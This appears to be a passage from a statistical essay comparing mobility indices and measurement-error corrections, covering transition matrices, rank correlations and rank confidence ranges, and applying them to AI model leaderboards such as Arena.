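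The second-eigenvalue index also gives the ladder economy and the sticky economy the same score. Apart from the eigenvalue that is always 1, the ladder's eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0, and the sticky economy's are 0.5 and 0.4. In both economies, half of any difference between rich and poor in their chances remains after one period. In the ladder economy, the chance of being in the middle class after one period is 0.5 wherever a person started. In the sticky economy, it is 0.5 for people who started there and 0.1 for everyone else. The index doesn't reflect this difference because it uses only the larger of the two eigenvalues.

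Mean first passage time is the only one of the four to rank the ladder above the jumper. A poor person takes 2.7 periods on average to become rich in the jumper economy, compared with 8 on the ladder. But reaching the middle takes 10 periods in the jumper economy and only 2 on the ladder, because so few people in the jumper economy stop there. The index falls to 0 if people in some class can never reach another, however much they move otherwise. It also assumes that the same probabilities apply in every period. QuantEcon's five-year matrix for US wealth implies that moving from the poorest fifth to the richest takes more than a century on average, although the US data do not closely follow the assumption of constant probabilities.

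These matrices cannot strictly describe thirds of a population. If each class began with a third of the people, half the people in the ladder economy would be in the middle class one period later. At least a sixth of the population would have to change class for the middle class to grow that much, so part of the ladder's mobility is structural.

None of the four indices directly measures unpredictability, the other meaning of mobility that Shorrocks identified. Parker and Rougier proposed a measure for each row of the matrix,

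$$m_i=\frac{n\sum_j p_{ij}^2-1}{n-1}$$

which is 0 if every destination is equally likely and 1 if the destination is certain. For the poor it is 0.25 on the ladder, 0.13 in the jumper economy and 0.31 in the sticky one. Their measure treats equal chances as the standard, which suits classes of equal size but can mislead otherwise. In Goodman's invented table it is 0.01 for the upper class and 0.08 for the other two, so the only class with any persistence appears the least predictable. Goodman had criticised an earlier index of uncertainty for the same reason.

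### Ranks without classes

Dividing a ranking into classes discards information. If ten models are split into two classes of five, a fall from first to fifth does not count as a move, but a fall from fifth to sixth does. Measures that use ranks directly avoid this problem.

The simplest option is to add up how many places each member moved. Spearman's correlation squares the moves first, which gives long ones more weight. If $d_i$ is the change in member $i$'s rank and there are no ties,

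$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's correlation instead counts the pairs of members whose order has reversed. If $D$ is that number,

$$\tau=1-\frac{4D}{n(n-1)}$$

Both equal 1 when the ranking is unchanged and −1 when it is completely reversed, so a lower correlation means more mobility. The table below applies these measures to an invented example of five models, A to E, that start in alphabetical order.

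| New order | Models that changed rank | Total places moved | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B A D C E | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C B A D E | 2 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B C D E A | 5 | 8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| C B E A D | 4 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

In BCDEA, every model's rank has changed, but only because A fell from first to last. The other four are in the same order as before. Kendall's correlation reflects this better than Spearman's, which squares A's fall of four places. BCDEA shows more mobility than CBEAD by Spearman's correlation but less by Kendall's.

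*A head-count measure of rank mobility and its directional decomposition* (Bossert, Can and D'Ambrosio, 2017) defends an even simpler measure, the share of members who change rank, which is the second column divided by the number of members. The paper argues that this measure is easy to understand and can be split into members who rose and members who fell. One of its axioms requires the same value whenever the same members change rank, however far they move. The measure is therefore higher for BADCE, where two pairs of neighbours swap, than for CBADE, where only the first and third models swap. Both correlations indicate more mobility in CBADE. On a leaderboard, one model's fall can shift many others by a place, so the head count can be very high even though few pairs have changed order.

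The same authors had earlier studied a measure related to Kendall's correlation. Bossert, Can and D'Ambrosio (2015), in *Measuring rank mobility with variable population size*, count 2 for each pair that reverses and 1 for each pair that becomes tied or stops being tied. They then divide by the square of the number of members, apart from a constant. They prove that this is the only kind of measure that meets four conditions:

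- It is zero only if the ranking has not changed.
- It has the same value if the two dates are exchanged.
- When one ranking lies on a shortest path between two others, the mobility of the two steps adds up to that of the whole move.
- It stays the same if each member is replaced by the same number of tied copies.

They acknowledge that some people may dispute the third condition.

A different set of axioms leads to Spearman's correlation. D'Agostino and Dardanoni (2009), in *The measurement of rank mobility*, wanted to measure the mobility of a subgroup within a larger ranking, such as one developer's models on a full leaderboard. They represent a reordering as a permutation matrix, which has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if the member ranked $i$ at the start is later ranked $j$, and zeros elsewhere. A partial permutation matrix includes only the subgroup's moves. According to the 2015 paper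 by Bossert and colleagues, D'Agostino and Dardanoni require consistency across subgroups, which leads to an index that is a sum of separate contributions. For a complete ranking, their index is equivalent to Spearman's correlation, which is based on the sum of members' squared changes in rank. Kendall's correlation does not have this form because it counts reversed pairs, and the two members of a pair may belong to different subgroups. *An axiomatic characterization of a class of rank mobility measures* generalises Spearman's correlation further and allows comparisons between subgroups of different sizes.

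### When the indices disagree

QuantEcon concludes from the disagreements that mobility matrices have no complete ordering and that any single index imposes one "by fiat". One response is to rank two cases only when all the evidence supports the same order, and to leave other pairs unranked.

D'Agostino and Dardanoni describe such a partial ordering for ranks, which matches what statisticians call the concordance ordering. It is based on the number of members who started in the top $i$ and finished in the top $j$, for every pair of cut-offs $i$ and $j$. One reordering shows more mobility than another if this number is never higher and is lower for at least one pair. By this test, BCDEA shows more mobility than BADCE, but BADCE and CBADE cannot be compared. BADCE has the same top two models as before but one new model in the top three, while CBADE has one new model in the top two but the same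 top three. Which of them seems to show more mobility can therefore depend on whether someone cares more about the top two or the top three.

Dardanoni had already proposed a similar ordering for transition matrices in 1993. Dardanoni (1995), in *Income distribution dynamics*, explains that the ordering applies only to matrices that have the same long-run class sizes and are monotone, meaning that people in higher classes always have better prospects than those in lower ones. One matrix is more mobile than another if, for every $i$ and $j$, no more people start in the lowest $i$ classes and finish in the lowest $j$ under the first matrix than under the second. He links greater mobility in this sense to a more equal distribution of lifetime income.

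Because of this caution, many comparisons have no answer. The ordering cannot rank any two of QuantEcon's three economies. The ladder economy cannot be ranked against the other two because half its people are in the middle class in the long run, compared with one in six in the others. The jumper and sticky economies have the same long-run class sizes, but the jumper is not monotone, because a rich person is more likely than a middle-class one to become poor. Matrices with equal-sized classes always meet the condition on class sizes, so the ordering is easier to use with them.

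Even where the ordering gives an answer, M can contradict it. Take two matrices with equal-sized classes, constructed here for illustration:

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3&0.1\\0.3&0.4&0.3\\0.1&0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.2&0.2\\0.3&0.5&0.2\\0.1&0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

$P$ and $Q$ are both monotone. The poor are more likely to become rich under $P$ than under $Q$, and the middle class is less likely to. Dardanoni's ordering ranks $P$ as more mobile, since fewer people who start poor finish below the top class and none of the other counts is higher. But more of the middle class stay where they are under $P$, so M is lower for $P$ (0.65) than for $Q$ (0.70). Bartholomew's index is the same for both.

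Cowell and Flachaire start with principles and derive mobility measures from them. The most important principle is that more movement should mean more mobility, and they show that common statistical measures can violate it. Suppose three people have log incomes of 1, 2 and 3. In one case these become 3, 2 and 3, so only one person's income changes. In another they become 3, 1 and 5, so all three change. A widely used mobility index, one minus the ordinary correlation between the two dates, is 1.0 in the first case but only 0.5 in the second. Spearman's correlation avoids this particular problem when there are no ties, because the ranks then have the same spread at both dates and the correlation depends only on the squared changes in rank.

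Cowell and Flachaire's other principles are that a measure should be decomposable, for example into upward and downward movement, and that its comparisons should stay consistent when all incomes are rescaled or shifted. They derive two families of measures. One uses powers of each person's starting and final status, with a parameter that determines whether upward or downward moves count more. They call the choice of this parameter normative. The other family sorts the changes in status and gives each a weight.

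Status can be a rank, so these measures could apply to a leaderboard. With ranks, the simplest measure in the second family equals a quarter of the average difference between the rank changes of two members drawn at random with replacement. For the five-model example, it is 0.24 for BADCE, 0.32 for CBADE, 0.40 for BCDEA and 0.52 for CBEAD. Like Kendall's correlation but unlike Spearman's, it shows more mobility in CBEAD than in BCDEA. It also ranks CBADE above BADCE, which the concordance ordering leaves unranked.

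## Separating real movement from error in mobility data

The mobility measures described so far treat each member's recorded class or rank as correct, so they count errors in the data as movement. Finding out how much of the movement is real requires extra information, such as data from a third date or a second measurement of the same thing.

### How error looks like movement

Suppose a population has two classes of equal size, rich and poor, and nobody ever changes class. At each date a survey misclassifies 10 percent of each class, and errors at different dates are independent. A household appears to stay in the same class if the survey is right both times (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or wrong both times (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so 82 percent of each class appear to stay. The diagonal of the matrix adds up to 1.64, which makes M equal to 2 − 1.64, or 0.36, when its true value is 0.

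The calculation can be extended to a population in which people do move. Label the classes +1 and −1, and let $e$ be the share of households misclassified at each date. Let $\rho$ be the persistence of the true class, meaning the correlation between a household's true class in one period and in the next. It is 1 if nobody moves and 0 under perfect mobility. If the true class follows a Markov chain, the correlation over $k$ periods is $\rho^k$. A mistake multiplies the label by −1, so on average the survey multiplies the true label by $(1-e)-e=1-2e$. This happens at both dates, so the correlation between the two recorded classes is $(1-2e)^2\rho^k$. With two equal classes, M is 1 minus that correlation:

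$$M_k=1-(1-2e)^2\rho^k$$

The table below applies the formula to three invented populations.

| Periods between the dates | Error only ($e=0.1$, $\rho=1$) | Movement only ($e=0$, $\rho=0.64$) | Both ($e=0.05$, $\rho=0.79$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

M is the same for all three over one period but differs over longer spans. Error alone gives the same M at every span, because the calculation always uses two measurements, however far apart they are. Real movement accumulates, so M rises as the span grows.

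The formula works only if the mistakes at the two dates are independent. If the survey misclassified the same 10 percent of households both times, nobody would appear to move and M would be 0. Errors can also hide movement. Someone who reports their usual income instead of this year's will seem not to have moved, even after an exceptionally good year. *Partial Identification of Economic Mobility* (Millimet, Li and Roychowdhury, 2019) reviews research on income surveys and concludes that errors carry over from one date to the next. The errors also tend to understate high incomes and overstate low ones. With errors like these, measured mobility could be too high or too low, although most economists assume that error inflates it.

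### Comparing several time spans

If errors are mostly independent, calculating M over several time spans should help to reveal them. QuantEcon's comparison for US household wealth, which uses matrices from Carroll and colleagues, can serve as such a test. It predicts mobility over longer spans by multiplying the five-year matrix by itself. If some of the five-year moves were errors, the multiplication would count the errors again and predict too much mobility. In the error-only population above, this method predicts an M of 0.59 over two periods, but the measured M is still 0.36.

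| Span | M in the data | M predicted from the five-year matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1989 | 0.559 | – |
| 1984–1994 | 0.664 | 0.743 |
| 1984–2003 | 0.736 | 0.873 |

M rises with the span, so the moves can't all be independent errors. But it rises more slowly than predicted, as it would if some of the moves were independent errors.

A constant amount of error doesn't fully explain the shortfall, though. Such error should reduce the matrix's second eigenvalue by about the same proportion at every span, and real movement should shrink it further by a steady percentage each year. QuantEcon's figures imply eigenvalues of 0.81 over five years, 0.69 over ten and 0.64 over nineteen. The eigenvalue fell 14 percent between five and ten years. At that rate it would have fallen about another 24 percent over the next nine years, but it fell less than 9 percent. This check is rough, because the reasoning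 is exact only for two classes and each matrix has its own sampling error, but it suggests that something besides error was slowing the rise in M.

One possibility is that some households really move much more than others. In an extreme case, half the population never moves and the other half lands in a random class every period. With two equal classes, the half who never move and half of the others are in their original class at any later date, which makes 75 percent in total. M is then 0.5 at every span, even though the survey data contain no errors. This is a simple version of the mover-stayer model, which Blumen, Kogan and McCarthy proposed in the 1950s to describe how workers move between industries.

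Carroll and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Families that made one large jump in the wealth ranking were significantly more likely to make another, and families with stocks or private businesses moved much more than the rest. But the repeated jumps could also come from error, because one badly misreported figure produces two large jumps, one away from the family's true position and one back. The difference between types of family is harder to attribute to error, although the value of a private business is harder to report accurately than a bank balance.

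A population in which nobody moves, but the survey misclassifies 14.6 percent of households at each date, would also have an M of 0.5 at every span. Its two-date matrices would be identical to those of the mover-stayer population. A third date would not distinguish the two, because each possible three-date history is as common in one population as in the other. With four dates, 56 percent of households in the mover-stayer population are recorded in the same class every time, compared with 53 percent in the population with errors. Over ten dates the figures are 50 and 21 percent, because random errors eventually affect most households, while stayers never appear to move.

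A quicker method is to measure everyone twice at nearly the same time. Hardly anyone can have changed class in between, so almost any difference between the two measurements must be due to error.

### Estimating reliability from three dates

When researchers have only one measurement at each date, they often use a method that the sociologist David Heise published in 1969. It separates reliability from stability and expresses both as correlations: reliability between two measurements of unchanged members, and stability between the true scores at two dates. If $R$ is the reliability and $s_{12}$ and $s_{23}$ are the stabilities over the two steps, the correlations between the recorded scores are

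$$r_{12}=R\,s_{12}\qquad r_{23}=R\,s_{23}\qquad r_{13}=R\,s_{12}s_{23}$$

Error reduces each correlation once, but real change reduces $r_{13}$ twice, because it spans both steps. Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third removes the stabilities:

$$R=\frac{r_{12}\,r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.80 over each step and 0.72 from the first date to the third. Reliability is then 0.64/0.72, or 0.89, and stability is 0.80/0.89, or 0.90 per step. With only two dates, we could not tell how much of the correlation's shortfall from 1 was error. The two-class formula for M has the same structure, with $(1-2e)^2$ as the reliability, so a misclassification rate of 10 percent gives a reliability of only 0.64.

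Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, set out the assumptions behind the method:

- Errors at one date are unrelated to errors at other dates and to the true scores.
- Reliability is the same at all three dates. If it varies, the formula gives the reliability at the middle date.
- The true score at the first date affects the third only through the second.

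The mover-stayer population violates the last assumption. All three of its correlations are 0.5, so Heise's formula gives a reliability of 0.5 and a stability of 1. The formula therefore attributes all the movement to error, although this population has no error.

Hout and Hastings applied the method to 265 questions in the General Social Survey, whose interviewers questioned the same Americans three times, at two-year intervals from 2006. Reliability was above 0.85 for 80 questions and between 0.70 and 0.85 for another 84. Median reliability was 0.92 for questions about facts and 0.66 for questions about attitudes. They checked the method on facts that cannot change, such as where a person was born. The true stability of these facts is 1, and the estimates for the demographic and religious ones were close to 1.

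Other estimates exceeded 1, the theoretical maximum. Five questions had reliabilities nearer to 1.1 than to 1, and another had 10. Sampling error can cause this, because the formula divides one set of estimates by another. If $r_{13}$ in the example above were 0.60 instead of 0.72, the reliability would be 1.07. Questions about employment had a different problem. Hout and Hastings suspected that people who had a job in 2006 and lost it in the recession were more likely to be working again by 2010 than people who had been out of work all along. The situation in 2006 would then affect 2010 directly, and the method could not separate reliability from stability. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* finds both weaknesses in the method generally. Its estimates can vary greatly between samples, especially when stability is low, and even a minor departure from the third assumption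 can bias them badly.

A good statistical fit doesn't rule out such a bias. *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data* (Hargens, Reskin and Allison, 1976) used the Science Citation Index to count the articles that 240 chemists published in each year from 1965 to 1968. Four dates are enough to test the model, and it fitted the data very well, with a reliability of about 0.64 and a year-to-year stability of 0.95. Taken literally, these estimates mean that more than a third of the variation in the counts came from clerical mistakes in the index, while the chemists' true output relative to one another hardly changed. Hargens and colleagues found neither result believable.

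They therefore counted the articles for 1967 again in a separate source, *Chemical Abstracts*. If the first count was as unreliable as the model implied, the second should often have disagreed with it. But the two agreed so closely that the original model could fit both only if their errors had a correlation of 0.82, which is unlikely for sources compiled by unrelated organisations. Hargens and colleagues proposed instead that each chemist has a tendency to publish, which changes slowly, and that the number of articles varies around it from year to year. A chemist may have four papers accepted one year and one the next without anyone miscounting. Under this model, the reliability of the index is 0.94 as a measure of articles published and 0.64 as a measure of the underlying tendency.

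Both versions fit the data equally well, so the choice between them depended on which was more plausible given what was known about chemists and citation indexes. Heise's method treats any variation that does not last as error, including real changes that are quickly reversed. Someone who wants to know which chemist is generally more productive may be happy to disregard a lucky year, but someone studying yearly changes in output would be discarding part of what they wanted to measure.

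### How much income mobility is error?

Economists who have tried to correct income mobility for error have mostly found that a large part of it disappears. *How Much of Observed Economic Mobility is Measurement Error?* (Glewwe, 2012) uses instrumental variables to study households in Vietnam. An instrumental variable here is a quantity that is correlated with true income but not with the mistakes in reported income. Any correlation between it and reported income must then come from true income, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the reported variation is error. Glewwe concluded that error accounted for at least 15 percent of measured mobility, and perhaps as much as 42 percent. An earlier study, *Economic Mobility in Vietnam in the 1990s* (Glewwe and Nguyen, 2002), put the share at half or more. The two ranges do not overlap, so the size of the correction is quite uncertain.

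Latent Markov models assume that each person has a true state, such as low pay or high pay, which changes according to a Markov chain, and that the survey sometimes records the wrong state. The researcher estimates the rates of movement and misclassification that best fit people's recorded histories. This requires data from at least three dates, for the same reason as Heise's method. Millimet and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Pavlopoulos and co-authors that used such a model for moves between low pay, high pay and being out of work. The study found less mobility after correcting for misclassification.

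Several other studies in their review reached the same conclusion by simulating incomes without error. McGarry found in 1995 that the poor were considerably less mobile in such simulated data. But McGarry defined error as changes in a household's income that don't carry over from one period to the next, so a one-off bonus counts as error, much as a good year did for the chemists. Several of these corrections also assume that errors at different dates are independent. Under that assumption, removing error normally lowers mobility, so the agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it seems.

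Replacing surveys with administrative records doesn't eliminate measurement error. Tax records omit concealed income, may define income differently from the researcher, and contain processing mistakes. Millimet and colleagues cite work by Kapteyn and Ypma showing that conclusions can change considerably with the assumptions about errors in survey and administrative data.

They make fewer assumptions and accept a range instead of a single estimate. They calculate which transition probabilities are possible if up to 10 percent of the sample is misclassified. For US households from 2004 to 2008, the ranges are wide even under their most restrictive assumptions. Of the households that were poor in 2004, between 27 and 65 percent were not poor in 2008. Of those that were not poor in 2004, between 2 and 11 percent were poor in 2008. With two classes, M is the sum of the probabilities of leaving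 each class, so it lies between 0.29 and 0.76. For 2008 to 2012, the range is 0.29 to 0.77. Mobility could therefore have been much higher or much lower in the second period, which began with the financial crisis, than in the first.

O'Neill and Sweetman find that the bias in transition matrices between generations is worst among the richest and poorest. Comparisons of mobility at the very top therefore need particular care.

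Most researchers mention error only as a caveat, according to Millimet and colleagues. Mengesha and colleagues, who calculate M for European countries, acknowledge that households may misreport their incomes. They compare their data with national statistics where these exist, and the two generally agree. But a survey can match the national distribution of income every year and still put many individual households in the wrong class, which raises M.

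### Sampling error in M

Even if every household is in the right class, M varies from one sample to another. Formby and colleagues derived standard errors for M and compared earnings mobility in the United States and West Germany from 1985 to 1990. With five equal-sized classes, M was 0.639 in the United States, with a standard error of 0.0075, and 0.588 in Germany, with a standard error of 0.0101. The gap is about four times its own standard error, so sampling alone is very unlikely to explain it. On the second-eigenvalue index, however, the values were 0.286 and 0.284, and the difference was not significant.

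Equal-sized classes make the calculation harder, because the researcher has to estimate the boundaries from the same sample. If the sample happens to include a few more rich households, the boundaries shift and some other households change class. In the American matrix, half of those who started in the poorest fifth stayed there. The usual formula for a proportion gives this entry a variance of 1.25 divided by the sample size. Allowing for the estimated boundaries gives a variance of 2.24 divided by the sample size, which makes the standard error about a third larger.

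To test whether US wealth mobility has fallen, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the households in the survey and recalculated the indices. Over spans of about twenty years, M fell from 0.736 for the span starting in 1984 to 0.719 for 1989 and 0.700 for 1994. That decline was not statistically significant, but the decline over spans of about ten years was. Millimet and colleagues cite evidence that survey answers have become less accurate. If the additional errors were independent, they would have raised M, so they would not explain a fall.

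A small standard error does not rule out misclassification. In the example with two classes and a 10 percent error rate, a survey of a million households would give an M of 0.36 with a standard error below 0.001, even though the true value is 0. Unlike surveys, leaderboards often include every model of interest, so there may be no sampling of models. The uncertainty is in each model's score.

### Uncertainty in ranks

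In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) present a method for ranking with uncertain scores. They rank American areas by estimates of how well children from poorer families in each area do as adults, so the ranking is uncertain too. The method gives each area a range of ranks that contains its true rank with a chosen probability, usually 95 percent. Their introductory example ranks five commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labour market.

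| Commuting zone | Estimated mobility | Standard error | 95 percent range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2–4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2–4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2–5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4–5 |

The range for Trenton comes from the differences between its estimate and each of the other four, with a confidence interval around each difference. The intervals must be wide enough that there is a 95 percent probability that all four contain the true differences. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes how to find that width. A computer simulates random errors of the estimated size many times and records the largest difference in each simulation, relative to its standard error. The 95th percentile of these values sets the width.

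The next step is to count the areas that are clearly better or worse than Trenton. Linton is clearly better and Albany is clearly worse, while the intervals for Gordon and Jordan include zero, so Trenton ranks somewhere from second to fourth. In general, if $a$ of the $p$ areas are clearly better and $b$ are clearly worse, the range runs from $a+1$ to $p-b$. Finding ranges for every area at once requires wider intervals that cover all possible pairs, although the results are the same in this small example. The method can also list the areas that might belong in the top few. Here, four of the five areas could be in the top two.

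Mogstad and colleagues show problems with a seemingly simpler method, which is to resample the data many times, rank the areas each time and report the range of ranks. When there are more than two areas, these ranges can miss the true rank more often than they should. They also perform badly when some true values are close together. An area that came first partly by luck will tend to do well in the resamples too, because they are all drawn from the data in which it was lucky. The PISA study of school students has used this method for its country rankings.

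A ranking is more informative when the gaps between estimates are large compared with their errors. The ranges of plausible ranks were fairly narrow for PISA, especially for countries near the top and bottom, and for the 50 most populous commuting zones. With all commuting zones included, or with smaller areas such as counties, the rankings became much less informative. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility Across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (2022), a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, describes a housing programme in Seattle and the surrounding county that helped poorer families move to neighbourhoods ranked in the top third for upward mobility. Of the 397 neighbourhoods in the ranking, all but two could plausibly have been in the top third.

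Uncertain ranks also affect measures of how closely two rankings agree. Economists often regress children's income ranks on their parents' ranks and use the slope as a measure of persistence. In the simplest case, this slope is Spearman's correlation. Chetverikov and colleagues warn that the standard errors from ordinary regression software are not valid here, because the researcher estimates both sets of ranks from the data. Their software calculates corrected standard errors.

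The same comparisons can help to judge whether two members of a ranking have really changed places. If one is clearly ahead at the first date and the other is clearly ahead at the second, their true order has probably reversed. Neither Gordon nor Trenton is clearly ahead of the other even at one date, so they could swap places in the next survey without any change in either.

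## Turning a leaderboard into a transition matrix

Searches of research papers and the wider web up to December 2026 found no Shorrocks index for an AI leaderboard. A few studies come close. *AI Cartography* (2026) compares models' published ranks with ranks it calculates after allowing for noise. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how well models handle long texts, diagrams how 26 models change places when the test includes longer texts. Both compare two rankings of the same models, but not rankings from different dates. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* follows models over time and finds frequent turnover among the leaders, but it measures models' usage, not their test rankings.

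The nearest precedent is from outside AI. *Invidious Comparisons* (2020) ranked dialysis centres in five three-year windows, graded them from A to F, and estimated a matrix of transitions between grades. An A went to 22 percent of centres and an F to 4 percent. Centres seldom kept an A for more than a couple of windows, and those with poor grades often moved to the middle. The paper treats this as further evidence that the grades are uncertain. That is plausible if a centre's quality changes slowly, but the matrix would look the same if the centres' quality had really changed.

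Anyone computing M for a leaderboard also has to make several choices first.

### Models or developers

A transition matrix can follow models or developers. A released model normally doesn't change. If the models and the mix of tasks stay the same, the models' true order does too, so any movement in their matrix must come from the measurement. Developers replace their models every few months, so a matrix of developers can contain true movement. It is also closer to Shorrocks's example of firms in a market, because it shows whether the same developers stay on top.

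Following developers requires choosing a model to represent each one. Raman and colleagues use each developer's highest-rated model at each date, which favours developers with many models. If a developer lists four equally good models, and each rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest rating will be about 5 points too high on average, while a single model's rating would have no such bias. A rule that doesn't depend on the ratings, such as taking the newest flagship, would avoid this.

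It isn't always clear what counts as one model. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, evaluates 53 models in 82 configurations, partly because many models can run with more or less reasoning. Arena also lists some models more than once. In July 2026, for instance, it added Claude Opus 5 to its text leaderboard at two levels of effort. Treating these as separate members counts the same model twice in the matrix.

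Matching entries between dates by name is unreliable. In March 2026, Arena added a date to the name of an older version of the image model grok-imagine-image and gave the original name to the latest version. A program that matched leaderboards from before and after the change by name would treat the new model as the old one.

### Arrivals and departures

Take an invented leaderboard of nine models, A to I, in alphabetical order. The top tier is the first three places, the middle tier is the next three, and the bottom tier is everything below. Two new models then enter in first and second place. All nine older models fall two places, although their order relative to one another is the same as before. B and C drop out of the top tier, and E and F drop out of the middle one. The matrix for the older models is

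$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac13&\tfrac23&0\\[2pt]0&\tfrac13&\tfrac23\\[2pt]0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and M is 0.67. If we leave out the newcomers and rank the nine older models again, nobody has moved and M is 0. The whole 0.67 resembles structural mobility, since the arrivals forced the moves.

Re-ranking the survivors is a good way to see whether the older models changed order, but a poor way to measure how long a model stays near the top, because models usually lose their place to newcomers. Adding a class for models that are not on the leaderboard would count arrivals and departures as moves, but its row would need the share of unlisted models that entered each tier, and nobody knows how many unlisted models there were. It is simpler to calculate M for the survivors and report the arrivals and departures separately.

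Using developers reduces the problem but does not remove it. Raman and colleagues use data covering 59 organisations, but only 14 developers appear in every quarter.

Models don't leave a leaderboard at random. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), one possible reason to retire a model is that several developers offer cheaper and strictly better ones. So the models still collecting votes after a year are not typical of those that started.

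When a model leaves a leaderboard based on votes, the order of the remaining models can also change. *The Leaderboard Illusion* demonstrates this with a simulation of four models whose strengths differ across two kinds of task. The mix of tasks changes halfway through. If one model is retired at that point, the final ranking is completely different from the ranking when all four continue, and two of the models rank too high. Ranking the remaining models again does not correct this, because their ratings are already distorted.

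### Where to draw the class boundaries

Now suppose nine developers, A to I, are again ranked in alphabetical order and split into three tiers of three. The table shows two invented reorderings, each made up of three swaps between neighbours.

| New order | Developers that changed rank | Kendall's tau | M with three tiers | M with single ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B A D C E G F H I | 6 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
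| B A C E D F H G I | 6 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.75 |

The matrices for the three tiers are

$$P_1=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac23&\tfrac13&0\\[2pt]\tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\\[2pt]0&\tfrac13&\tfrac23\end{pmatrix}\qquad P_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the first reordering, C and D swap across the boundary between the top and middle tiers, and F and G swap across the next one. In the second, all three swaps happen within a tier, so M is 0. Kendall's tau is the same for both reorderings, and the difference in M comes entirely from where the boundaries are.

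Making every rank its own class removes the boundaries, and M is then 0.75 in both cases. But this matrix contains only ones and zeros, so M is the share of developers that changed rank, multiplied by 9/8. The matrix also breaks the condition that Shorrocks used to keep M at or below 1. A developer that changes rank has a 0 on the diagonal and a 1 elsewhere in its row, and no weights can make the 0 the larger of the two. If all nine developers changed rank, M would be 1.125. A value of 1 would mean that exactly one developer had kept its rank, not that the starting order was uninformative.

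The width of the classes matters in real data too. When *AI Cartography* adjusted a large leaderboard for noise, only one of the models in the top 1 percent stayed there, but about 90 percent of those in the top tenth did. A narrow top class would therefore make the top of the leaderboard look much less stable than a wide one would. In *ATLAS*, the same three models lead whether or not the longest texts count, so a top class of three shows no movement, even though the first two swap places and GPT-5.2 falls from fourth to eighth.

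There is no correct number of tiers. If the conclusion depends on the number chosen, it is safest to report M for several sets of boundaries, along with a measure that doesn't use tiers, such as Kendall's tau.

### Ties, small numbers and time spans

Tied scores are common on fixed tests, where a score is a whole number of solved tasks. A tie at the boundary between two tiers can create movement even when scores stay the same. Suppose two of the nine developers tie for third and fourth place at both dates, and the last place in the top tier is assigned at random each time. Half the time, a different developer gets that place at the second date, and M is 0.33. Keeping tied members in their previous order prevents this.

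Arena gives each model a unique rank, however small the gap between ratings, but counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. These ties cannot serve as classes, because a model may be tied with both a stronger model and a weaker one that are not tied with each other.

With so few members, M moves in large steps. In the nine-developer example, one swap across a boundary raises M from 0 to 0.33. Chance also has a large effect. If the second ranking were completely random, M would average 1, as it should under perfect mobility, but its standard deviation would be 0.25, compared with 0.07 for 90 developers in three tiers.

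If every rank is a class, M would rise as more models are added within the same range of scores, because the models are closer together. *Whose Gold?* calculated that the chance of at least one model changing place would rise from 28 percent on a six-model leaderboard to 86 percent with ten models in the same range, and to more than 99.9 percent with twenty. This matters less with a few broad tiers, because most models are not close to a boundary.

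Choosing the time span is also difficult. A year gives developers time to overtake one another, but many of the older models will have stopped receiving votes by the end of it. Most models remain over a month, but there may be little true movement to detect. A long span is also more likely to include a change in the test. In May 2026, for example, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chat sessions, then spent about a month adding earlier ones, so scores could shift for weeks after the announcement. In July it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onward. An M that spans either change partly reflects Arena's decisions.

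### Scores that nobody measures again

In the earlier survey example, misclassifying households created movement because the survey measured everyone twice. On a fixed test, people usually run a model once and leave its score on the leaderboard, so a score that was too high by chance stays too high.

Xu and colleagues estimated how much the order on SWE-bench Verified would vary with a different draw of tasks. Two models tied at ninth and tenth place each had an 80 percent rank interval from 5th to 21st. But if nobody reruns the models already on the list, their scores will be the same next year, and M calculated among them will be 0, however noisy the scores are. That stability is not evidence that the benchmark is reliable, because the models were not measured again.

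In a matrix of developers, a developer that released a model between the two dates would have a new score with a new error, while one that released nothing would keep its old error and appear steadier for that reason alone.

Burkert and colleagues keep their test items private so that developers cannot train on them, and they regularly add models to a public leaderboard. Private items protect the scores of later models, but adding models does not make an older model's score more certain, which requires running the older model again.

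Votes do provide new measurements, but if a rating uses all the votes so far, many of the votes in the second rating were also in the first. For a simple average of $n_1$ votes at the first date and $n_2$ votes in total at the second, the correlation between the two errors is $\sqrt{n_1/n_2}$. For a model that goes from 4,000 votes to 5,000, the correlation is 0.89, so most of the error in the first rating carries over to the second. Ratings from votes are more complicated than simple averages, but their errors are correlated for the same reason. Using only the votes cast since the first date would give a separate measurement, but a noisier one.

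Some models also get more new votes than others. Arena may show new and leading models more often, and a model gets no more votes once Arena retires it from battles. Older models near the bottom of the list may therefore look stable largely because people have stopped comparing them.

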